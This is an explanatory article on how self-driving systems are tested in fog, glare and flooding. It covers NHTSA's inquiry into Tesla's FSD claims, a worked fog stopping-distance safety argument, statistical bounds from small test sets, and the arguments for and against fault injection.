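Tesla has made public claims about how well its system copes with poor visibility but has said little publicly about how it tests the system. According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The July letter quotes a post by the company that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or use. It also asked for Tesla's tests of photon counting in poor visibility, and how Tesla defines "regressions", a measure it often uses in internal documents.

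None of these statements describes an experiment in which Tesla damaged labels or sensor recordings to find out when the system fails. Tesla may well run such experiments, since they are easy for a company with so many recordings. Ford's explanation to the NTSB is more informative, because Ford gave a limit and the reason for it, but Ford was also describing its design, not a test with injected faults. Both companies have an interest in how their systems appear, and outsiders can't check their accounts without the underlying results.

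### A worked safety argument

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a car travelling at 90 km/h can stop for a stationary vehicle in fog. The car covers 25 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 + 25²/(2 × 6), or about 65 metres. In tests with simulated fog, the system detects the stopped vehicle from 90 metres away when visibility is 150 metres, 70 metres when it is 100, and 35 metres when it is 50. The developer's argument then has four steps.

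| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a stopped vehicle if it detects it less than 65 metres away | Braking calculation and track tests |
| Fault type | Fog delays detection | Recordings in real and simulated fog |
| Observed tolerance | The car can stop if visibility is at least 100 metres | Closed-loop tests at several fog densities |
| Real conditions stay within the tolerance | When visibility is below 100 metres, the car recognises this and slows down | Tests of the visibility software in real fog |

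Mutation supplies the third step. The Tesla inquiry concerns the fourth, which usually lacks support. A developer can't prevent fog from reducing visibility below 100 metres, so the car has to recognise when this happens. The strength of the evidence that it can do so depends on the number of separate occasions with dense fog, regardless of how many images each one yields. If the software recognised the fog on all 20 occasions in the test set, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 300 occasions and no failures, the limit would be 1%. NHTSA's question about the number of fog and dust examples therefore matters more than its question about the total size of the dataset.

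The tolerance may also be wrong, because simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog in the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues. The developer would need at least some tests in measured real fog to support the tolerance.

The argument also changes if a human has to brake. A driver who needs three seconds to take over travels 75 metres before the brakes engage, so the total stopping distance is about 127 metres. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, an alert issued when the stopped vehicle appears is too late. The system has to react to the fog itself, and the car must already have slowed to about 75 km/h for this driver to stop within 100 metres.

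For faults in the training data, an audit replaces the visibility software. If a detector still performs safely after training with 10% of the pedestrian boxes missing, the developer must show that annotators missed fewer than 10%, both overall and among the distant and partly hidden pedestrians they overlook most often. If an audit of 1,000 pedestrians includes only 50 from that group and finds two of them unlabelled, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. The developer must also measure the tolerance for that group in an experiment that removes its boxes specifically, rather than boxes chosen at random.

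### Rare conditions and unknown faults

Supporters of fault injection argue there is no other practical way to test rare conditions. In April 2025 Tesla reported that employees had taken 1,500 trips covering 15,000 miles in a trial of its ride-hailing service. If a dangerous combination of glare and a stopped car comes up once in 100,000 miles, a trial that long has only a 14% chance of including it. A tester can add the glare to a thousand recordings in an afternoon, and nobody is hurt if the system fails.

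Rarity is a weaker reason to inject faults for a company with millions of cars on the road. Tesla has claimed that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 100 million miles would occur about twice a day. But the company also has to recognise it in the data, and Tesla couldn't identify all its FSD crashes in a uniform way. A better reason for a company with a large fleet to inject faults is control. The tester knows exactly when an injected fault began and how severe it was, and can repeat the same scene after every software update.

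Critics reply that a system can pass tests for every listed fault and still fail on an unlisted one. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes such a risk. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph, and the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but later suspended service in Dallas and five other cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Simulated rain that blurs camera images would not test whether a car recognises deep water on the road. Waymo may have tested for flooding before the recall, but any such tests didn't prevent the failure.

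A pass rate over chosen faults can't be turned into a probability of safe driving, because nobody knows what share of real failures those faults cover. This limit doesn't apply to narrower claims, such as that a detector tolerates a given loss of LiDAR points, or to failed tests, which are useful even if the list of faults is incomplete. Developers can estimate how incomplete their list is by checking each new incident against it. If most incidents involve listed conditions, the problem is more likely to be the tested severities or the response to failed tests. Adding more severity levels to the old tests won't help much if most incidents involve conditions missing from the list.
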